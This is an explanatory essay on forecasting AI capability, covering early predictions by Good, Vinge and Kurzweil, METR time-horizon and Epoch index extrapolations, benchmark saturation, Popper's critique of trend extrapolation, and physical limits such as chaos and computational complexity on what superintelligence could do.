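# Where rising AI capability leads: extrapolation to very high skill, outcomes from catastrophe to abundance, and why the forecasts are hard to test

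## Three claims inside one forecast

The measured capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning what they can do on tasks when someone uses them well, has risen for decades. Some people extend that rise to skill far above the human level, often as far as superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some expect catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable, irreversible loss. Others expect abundance, a state in which AI makes most goods, services and discoveries cheap and people share in them. Many expect something in between. The dispute is about what follows from very high capability and how anyone could find out beforehand.

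The British statistician I. J. Good made an early forecast of this kind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value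 could be negative.

That forecast contains three separate claims. The capability claim is that AI will reach some level C, perhaps by a stated date. Good's C is ultraintelligence, and his date is the end of the century. The effects claim is that a system at level C can do something, X. Good's X is designing successors, each better than the last. The value claim is that a world with X in it is good or bad. Good said the gain or loss would be enormous but declined to say which it would be.

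Other writers have divided the forecast differently. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, surveyed the case for three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow, and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. The first two claims concern capability, and the third combines effects and value. Separating effects from value is useful because people who agree about what a machine could do often disagree about whether they would want it.

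A person can reject the capability claim, or accept one of the three claims and reject the next. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a world called AI-Fizzle, in which the cost of data and computation climbs so steeply with performance that humans remain cheaper and more reliable for most jobs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machines might stop at being "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing rather uninspired music and poetry. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

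Someone else may accept that AI will become very capable but doubt the predicted effects. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The editor's example, psychical research, is a weak one, since the lack of progress there is most likely because there was nothing to find. But the objection does not depend on that example. Even a very capable AI could be delayed because the necessary data do not exist yet, or because an experiment takes ten years no matter who runs it.

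The value claim can fail even when the other two hold. Aaronson and Barak give two of their worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, similar technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and widens access to healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, it extends surveillance and destroys jobs while a tiny elite grows rich. The difference is partly factual, since it depends on who gets the gains, and partly a matter of judgement. Aaronson and Barak remark that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia.

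A machine's abilities also don't determine what it will do. A machine able to cure diseases or seize a power grid will do neither unless it aims to or someone directs it to. Arguments about catastrophe often depend on such an aim or direction, which a demonstration of capability does not establish.

### Hope and fear from the same extrapolation

In the early texts, optimists and pessimists began with similar pictures of the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machines, once they could think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

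*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. He supposed that engineers would build a good enough machine for perhaps 100 million dollars and set it to design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. His reasoning is the same for both outcomes until the last step, which concerns the machines' aims.

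By 1962 Good had described some outcomes between catastrophe and abundance. He predicted that medicine would make giant strides every month. Eliminating disease would then cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to propose political and economic remedies for the problems their success had caused. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and a few pages later it raises the possibility that the human race will become redundant.

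The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name at a NASA symposium, using "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of human affairs stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of the runaway, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This complaint fits the 1965 passage Vinge quotes better than the 1959 lecture, which explicitly mentions extermination.

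Vinge describes as wide a range of outcomes as Good does. He lists physical extinction among the possibilities and says it may not be the most frightening. At the other end, he describes immortality and a golden age in which progress continues. He declines to choose between them because he thinks the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He therefore treats the value claim in a third way, accepting the claims about capability and effects but denying that we can judge the result by present standards.

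Vinge also described what people should see if no singularity was coming. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues believed. If so, the hardware of the early 1990s might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware improvement would then level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", but Vinge thought people would probably regard this as a golden age too, so a good outcome need not require extreme capability.

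The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known date. As Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict human-level AI in 2029. Like Vinge, he extrapolated a hardware trend. That trend could not confirm his added assumption that enough hardware would lead to human-level intelligence.

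### Forecasts, conditions and scenarios

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by a certain date. A probability forecast attaches a number to the claim. A forecaster who gives 70% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. One such forecast can hardly be wrong by itself, since a 70% event should fail to happen three times in ten. Over many 70% forecasts, though, about seven in ten should come true, and if only four in ten do, the forecaster was overconfident.

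The number may come from a record of similar cases or from a model. Erdil's essay gives an example of a model. Evolution found the human brain's learning algorithm, and thermodynamic limits suggest it used no more than 10^45 arithmetic operations. AI developers have so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30. If we assume the amount they need to find a better algorithm lies between those figures, with each power of ten equally likely, we can estimate their chance of success. Erdil expected the total used to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. This would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, giving a chance of roughly 16 to 20%. Erdil takes 20%, halves it because the model may be wrong, and reaches 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.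 The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely. Someone who thinks the search will take close to 10^45 operations would get a figure near zero from the same facts.

A forecasting question resolves when someone decides, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the event happened. This requires a deadline and an event that outsiders can recognise. In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that his machines would arrive in 1978, and that guess resolved as false, as did his forecast for the twentieth century. Vinge's forecast is harder to resolve. In his abstract, he predicted "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, a window that closed in March 2023, but he gave no test for whether we have the means to create something nobody has yet created. In the body of the paper, he forecast the creation itself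 within the same thirty years, then gave a different window, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Forecasters who want a question they can resolve therefore replace phrases such as "human-level" with a named test and a passing score, and accept that the test may measure less than they meant.

A conditional forecast has the form "if C, then ...". It resolves only if C comes true, and otherwise it lapses. In a 1959 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", on condition that someone built one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Taken literally, that means between about 1972 and 1989. No such brain appeared by then, so the guess will fail if one arrives before 2059 and lapse if none does. Modern work on Good's feedback loop is often conditional too. For example, Davidson,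 Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* what happens to the pace of progress once AI systems can design and build more capable ones.

The three claims form a chain of conditionals. If the vertical bar means "given that", the probability of a bad outcome by way of X is

P(C) × P(X occurs | C) × P(bad | C and X).

Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching level C and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, while another puts the chance of reaching C at 50% and the chance of catastrophe after that at 10%. Both will report a 5% chance of catastrophe. But if C became certain, the first person's figure should rise to 50% and the second's only to 10%. Readers can't see this difference from a bare probability of catastrophe, so a useful forecast states what its probability is conditional on.

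A scenario describes one possible course of events and need not carry a probability. Aaronson and Barak say they don't try to assign probabilities to their five worlds, because their aim is to make assumptions explicit. Scenarios are useful for that, but they can mislead readers who treat them as forecasts, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Muehlhauser refuses to tell detailed stories about the future for this reason. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Its ending may be more likely than that, because other events could also lead to it.

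Fiction adds its own bias. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) points out that novelists and scriptwriters are paid to entertain, and that nothing suggests the most entertaining future is the most useful one to prepare for. It also warns that utopian and dystopian extremes draw attention away from the wide range of outcomes between them.

### How researchers measure capability

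The basic tool for measuring the capability claim is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare over time, but each works only over a limited range. If a benchmark is much too hard or too easy for a system, the score is near zero or the maximum and shows little about further progress. A benchmark also covers only what somebody thought to test. Erdil reprints a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do, and it omits programming, mathematics and image generation, all prominent by 2025.

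A time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time. Researchers ask skilled people to complete a range of tasks and record how long each takes. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A common form of the curve is

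p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls away. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Take an invented system with a horizon of one hour and b equal to 1. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of fifteen minutes or less, so the choice of success rate matters a good deal. The hour, moreover, is human time. The system may finish in two minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for an hour.

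A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, so that a comparison can continue after the older tests have become too easy. One method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each system an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D, and it assumes that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D))),

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer then searches for the values of A, D and k that best match all the known scores. Two systems that never sat the same test can share a scale if enough other systems link their tests.

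The scale has no natural zero or unit, and no number on it marks the point where a system far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Anyone who extends the curve to level C has to justify separately which value counts as C.

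## Extending a capability trend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, extends the curve to some date or level, and states how far off the answer could be. The best-known extrapolations of AI capability start from the time horizons published by METR, a research non-profit. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

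### Choosing the measure

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. Typically about four professionals try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian describe this procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), then reanalyse the data with their own statistical models.

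These figures apply only to this kind of work. METR's page of latest measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The objection is stronger against the horizons than against their growth rate. If METR's participants all took twice as long as a better sample would have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

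ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Testing for another possible bias would require data that METR has not released. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, so the newest systems' horizons would be underestimated and true growth would be faster than METR estimates.

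The forecast also depends on the success rate chosen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99% (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that the 50% and 80% trends look alike. But the horizon is shorter at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated at least 16 hours at 50%, while the chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows 4 hours at 80%. At a constant doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about two doublings after the 50% horizon.

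A harder problem is that no measure of capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nothing comparable exists for AI. A higher score shows that one system is better than another, but not how much better. Claims that progress is exponential or slowing therefore depend on the scale used.

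Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each task was for AI systems, and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the statistical model doesn't include release dates, so the growth is purely an observed pattern.

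Epoch's index has wider coverage, but its scores lack an easily understood unit. According to Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Epoch has since changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so comparisons between editions are slightly imprecise. Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

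In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to several estimates made directly from METR's data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the two measures on the same systems.

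### From twelve hours to a working year

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Suppose we want to know when the best system will reach 2,000 hours, roughly one working year. The number of doublings is

log2(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4,

and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait.

The doubling time depends on which systems are included in the fit. When METR introduced its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it calculated a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. The longer figure is slightly below the seven months in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Later estimates are mostly near four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80%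 horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Doubling time | Who states it | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, systems since 2024 | November 2027 |
| about four months | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | July 2028 |
| 196 days | METR, full series since 2019 | January 2030 |

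The dates span more than two years, although every row uses the same starting point and the same kind of curve.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the extrapolated date is December 2028 from the low end and September 2027 from the high end.

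In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely, and the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower delays the extrapolated trend by about a third of a doubling, which is one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one. The 89-day and 196-day figures predate the correction, and because it lowered recent values most, a new fit would probably give somewhat slower growth.

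*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly fewer than two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A month later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which passed the forecast's 20th percentile with over seven months left in the year. An exponential curve was a reasonable choice, but growth was faster than the long-run doubling time implied.

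The fastest recent growth rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system attempts tasks and gets a score that rewards success. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it takes up a sizeable share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

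There is also evidence of acceleration. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in the research. Naam is less convinced, because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. The cause matters for extrapolation because gains from AI assistance could keep compounding, while gains from catching up end once a company draws level with its rivals.

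### An exponential and a distant ceiling

The example assumed exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles in equal periods without end. Many processes that begin this way level off, and the usual model for them is a logistic curve, which rises towards a ceiling K. (METR also uses a logistic curve to relate success to task length, but that is a separate calculation.) If an exponential starts at x0 and grows at rate r, its value is

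x(t) = x0 · e^(rt).

The logistic curve with the same start and the same early growth is

L(t) = K / (1 + (K/x0 − 1) · e^(−rt)).

If x0 is far below K, this is very nearly

L = x / (1 + x/K).

The logistic is therefore lower than the exponential by a factor of about 1 + x/K. It is 1% lower when the exponential is at a hundredth of the ceiling K, 9% lower at a tenth of K, and 50% lower when the exponential reaches K.

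With a ceiling of 160 hours, or four working weeks, the logistic is at about 14.5 hours when the exponential is at 16. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so that measurement can't distinguish the two curves. Measurements of earlier systems are even less useful, because the curves differed by only 5% one doubling earlier and 2.5% two doublings earlier. Seven doublings after the 16-hour point, however, the forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 14, with the exponential at 2,048 hours and the logistic at 148.

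METR explains on its web page why it fits an exponential. Its original paper compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a finite date, for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that when only the early part of a logistic is fitted, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is real and is a reason not to estimate the ceiling, K, from these data, but it doesn't suggest that K is large.

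This exponential trend will probably end, as sceptics sometimes argue on the grounds that every exponential in nature has ended. But that argument is as consistent with a ceiling at 160,000 hours as with one at 160. A forecaster can't choose between them without evidence about what would stop the growth.

### When the test runs out

Checking an extrapolation also requires new measurements, which have become hard to get for the strongest systems. METR estimates a system's horizon from a mixture of tasks it can and can't do. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound on its horizon. METR now warns that its suite is unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. In June 2026, it reported three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

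Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of interactive environments that people can solve, can depend heavily on the harness, the software through which a model receives its inputs and takes its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, though the higher one may be closer to what a customer could get from the system. The choice of score affects any extrapolation, because a trend line drawn through 99.9% has almost no room left to rise.

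FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of its most difficult mathematics problems, lasted fourteen months before Epoch declared it saturated, or too easy to separate the strongest systems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores can't go above 100%, so the flattening of the curve doesn't show whether mathematical ability has stopped growing.

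Test designers respond by building harder tests, but that can change what they measure. METR's November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend fitted to the old tasks can't simply be extended to tasks like these.

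Naam argues that work inside AI companies follows a different, slower trend. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons predicted from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends imply.

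That is a serious challenge to extending a benchmark trend to real work. It has a weakness, however, because company staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder work as the models improve, success rates will rise slowly even while capability rises fast. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem but is less realistic. Epoch's own staff found a similar gap on a small scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

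### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for distrusting extrapolation. He thought that historicists, who held that social science should discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course, had confused trends with laws.

A law is a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. Newton's law of gravity, for example, covers planets nobody has observed yet. A trend describes what happened in a particular place and period, such as growth in a country's population. A law and a description of present conditions together yield a prediction, but a trend alone doesn't, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper remarked that a population trend could persist for centuries and then change within a decade.

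Popper allowed that if we can explain a trend by laws and conditions, we can predict that it will continue while those conditions last. The historicist's error is to forget the conditions and assume the trend will continue regardless. Moore's law, despite its name, is a trend that depends on conditions. So is the doubling of time horizons, which depends on growing investment, more chips, new training methods and tasks that a program can score. A more careful forecaster would specify which of these have to continue, and for how long, for the 2,000-hour forecast to hold.

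Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods. A person who could state next year's discovery today, with good grounds for it, would already have made the discovery. Popper claimed that this holds for any predictor, human or machine, and for whole societies of predictors. AI progress seems to be a clear case, since it depends on ideas that researchers haven't had yet.

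A forecaster can reply that predicting how much progress will happen doesn't require predicting what the discoveries will be. An insurer can estimate next year's car accidents without knowing who will crash. The time horizon METR measures grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Between those two models, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody had to foresee how reasoning models would work to expect longer horizons. In one forecasting tournament, simple extrapolation beat individual forecasters.

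The reply is good, but the same episode also supports Popper. Growth was much faster after 2024 than over the whole series, and reasoning models arrived in late 2024. If they helped cause this, a new idea changed the slope of the trend, and someone fitting a curve in 2023 could not have anticipated it. Insurers can rely on accident rates because they have many years of data on millions of drivers whose crashes are mostly independent. AI has had only a few large changes of method, and one of them can shift every later point on the chart.

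A different reply is that we sometimes know a discovery is possible before anyone makes it. Engineers before the Wright brothers didn't know how to build an aeroplane, but they knew from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Such knowledge gives a forecaster something to reason from other than past performance. It doesn't refute Popper, because knowing that something is possible isn't the same as knowing how or when someone will do it.

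### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil builds his case on the human brain, a possibility proof of this kind. He contrasts two ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from what AI systems can do and how fast they have improved. The other starts from how hard a task is, judging by the resources the brain uses, the available training data and how much effort it takes to tell a system whether it has succeeded. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do at all, or does very badly, he prefers to reason from difficulty. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks people who extrapolate will badly underestimate that value.

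His evidence is a series of failed assessments of AI. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in 20 years, and extrapolated that getting there would take another century or more. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne said automation depended on programmers being able to write explicit procedures, just before neural networks learned to do many tasks that nobody could write procedures for. Later that decade a popular book described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, before systems appeared that could write and draw.

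Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs the calculation. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and 23% of those could be automated profitably, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation cuts the cost of these tasks by 15%, which raises productivity on them by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for somewhat better language models, but objects that it holds the list of tasks AI could affect fixed for ten years.

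For his own method, Erdil asks what would be enough to build a neural network that matches the brain on a given task. The brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so training should need no more than about 10^24 operations. The network would also need as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. In March 2025, Erdil judged that developers could already get enough computation and data for most tasks but lacked the algorithm. He estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, based on how long finding that algorithm might take.

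The same reasoning suggests which tasks should be automated first. According to Moravec's paradox, some tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and recognising objects, are hard for machines, and vice versa. A common explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent. Erdil concludes that people have less efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning than for perception and movement, so science should be easier to automate than it looks.

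Erdil's criticism of extrapolation partly targets forecasts made in other ways. Frey and Osborne and the book on prediction assumed that future AI would be good at the same kinds of task as existing AI, and didn't fit a curve to measurements. Hanson did extrapolate, but from experts' impressions of progress. None of these cases shows that a trend in measured performance fails on the tasks it covers, and Erdil accepts that such trends are useful for those tasks. The ten years covered by Acemoglu's forecast are also not over yet.

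Reasoning from difficulty also depends on extrapolation. Erdil's estimate for 2030 assumes that the computation used for AI will keep growing. The brain figures are also uncertain. Kurzweil's estimate was ten times Erdil's, a small difference in this context, but the doubts about single neurons that Vinge mentioned would have raised the requirement by many powers of ten. A trend forecast can at least be checked against a new measurement every few months, while an estimate of how hard it is to find the brain's algorithm might go untested for years.

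The prediction about the order of tasks is easier to check, and it has been fairly accurate so far. Models went from struggling with mathematics to saturating a benchmark in little more than a year. METR's finding that models lag on judgement also fits, because programs can't easily score judgements, which makes it harder to train models to improve at them. But the method has no fixed rule for weighing data, algorithms and the ease of getting feedback against one another. If judgement had improved before mathematics, a defender could have explained that too, by pointing to the vast amount of written argument available for training.

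The two methods conflict most directly over the 2,000-hour example. If a year-long software project is a longer version of what Opus 4.6 already does, the trend is the better guide by Erdil's own rule. But if it requires an ability current systems barely have, such as learning from months of experience on one project, the trend may be little help in predicting when they will acquire it.

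## What arbitrarily high skill could mean

People who agree that AI skill will keep rising may still picture very different machines, such as a tireless professional or something close to an oracle. Anyone describing what a system at some high level C could do first needs to specify the kind of skill they mean.

### Five readings

At its most modest, arbitrarily high skill could mean that an AI system matches the best human at a task, such as by translating contracts as well as the best legal translator alive. It could also mean that the system exceeds every human, as chess programs have for about two decades. A higher standard still is perfect play, in which the system never makes a move that worsens the result it could have forced. Nobody has shown that any chess program plays perfectly, and newer programs still beat older ones. In draughts, computer scientists announced in 2007 that they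 had solved the game and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

Superintelligence requires breadth across nearly all cognitive tasks, which a chess program lacks, but it doesn't require perfection at any of them.

Skill could also stay at the human level while speed and numbers grow. A system that works 100 times as fast as a person gets through a 2,000-hour working year in 20 hours, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Speed and copies help with different work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out. When debugging a complex system, each fix reveals the next problem, so working faster shortens the job but adding a thousand copies may not.

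These readings can diverge widely, as noughts and crosses shows. A child who has learned never to lose has reached the skill ceiling, the best performance that the task allows any agent. Matching the best human is then the same as perfect play, and exceeding every human is impossible. Running a million copies of the child at high speed would produce more draws but no better play. The claim that AI will exceed people at everything is therefore false if taken literally, and "nearly all tasks" has to mean tasks that leave room for improvement.

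### Where skill runs out

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how much better than people a machine could be if it had as much cognitive ability and computing power as anyone likes but still had to obey the laws of physics. It might have little advantage at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly or because they are too hard for anything to do well. Their examples of tasks that are too hard come from chaos theory.

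In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e0 and doubles every two days. After t days it is

e(t) = e0 · 2^(t/2).

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, it lasts for

T = 2 · log2(E/e0) days.

Measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely divides e0 by a million, which adds 2 · log2(1,000,000), or about 40 days, to the forecast. Another millionfold improvement adds another 40 days. These gains are upper limits, because a forecast also contains errors from imperfect theories, rounding and outside disturbances, which better instruments don't remove. Quantum uncertainty also eventually limits how precise the measurements can be. For comparison, Heninger and Johnson report that detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

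Pinball is harder to predict because errors grow about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc, according to a figure cited in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. At that rate, a millionfold better measurement would let a player predict eight or nine more bounces.

Computational complexity imposes a similar limit. If the only way to solve a problem is to try every setting of n on-off switches, there are 2^n settings to try, and a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. A cleverer method might avoid the search, and mathematicians haven't ruled one out for many important problems. They have for some, such as perfect play in a version of chess extended to boards of any size, where the time needed grows exponentially with the board whatever the method. But these results apply to exact answers in the hardest cases. A delivery company can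 do very well without finding the shortest possible route, so complexity limits perfect performance far more than it limits doing better than people.

Other limits come from missing information. A conventional statistical test needs roughly 20,000 tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time, and no amount of intelligence makes 20 tosses enough. Slow experiments are a less rigid limit. In a ten-year medical trial, a better scientist might find an early sign that predicts survival, though somebody would still have to check that the sign was reliable.

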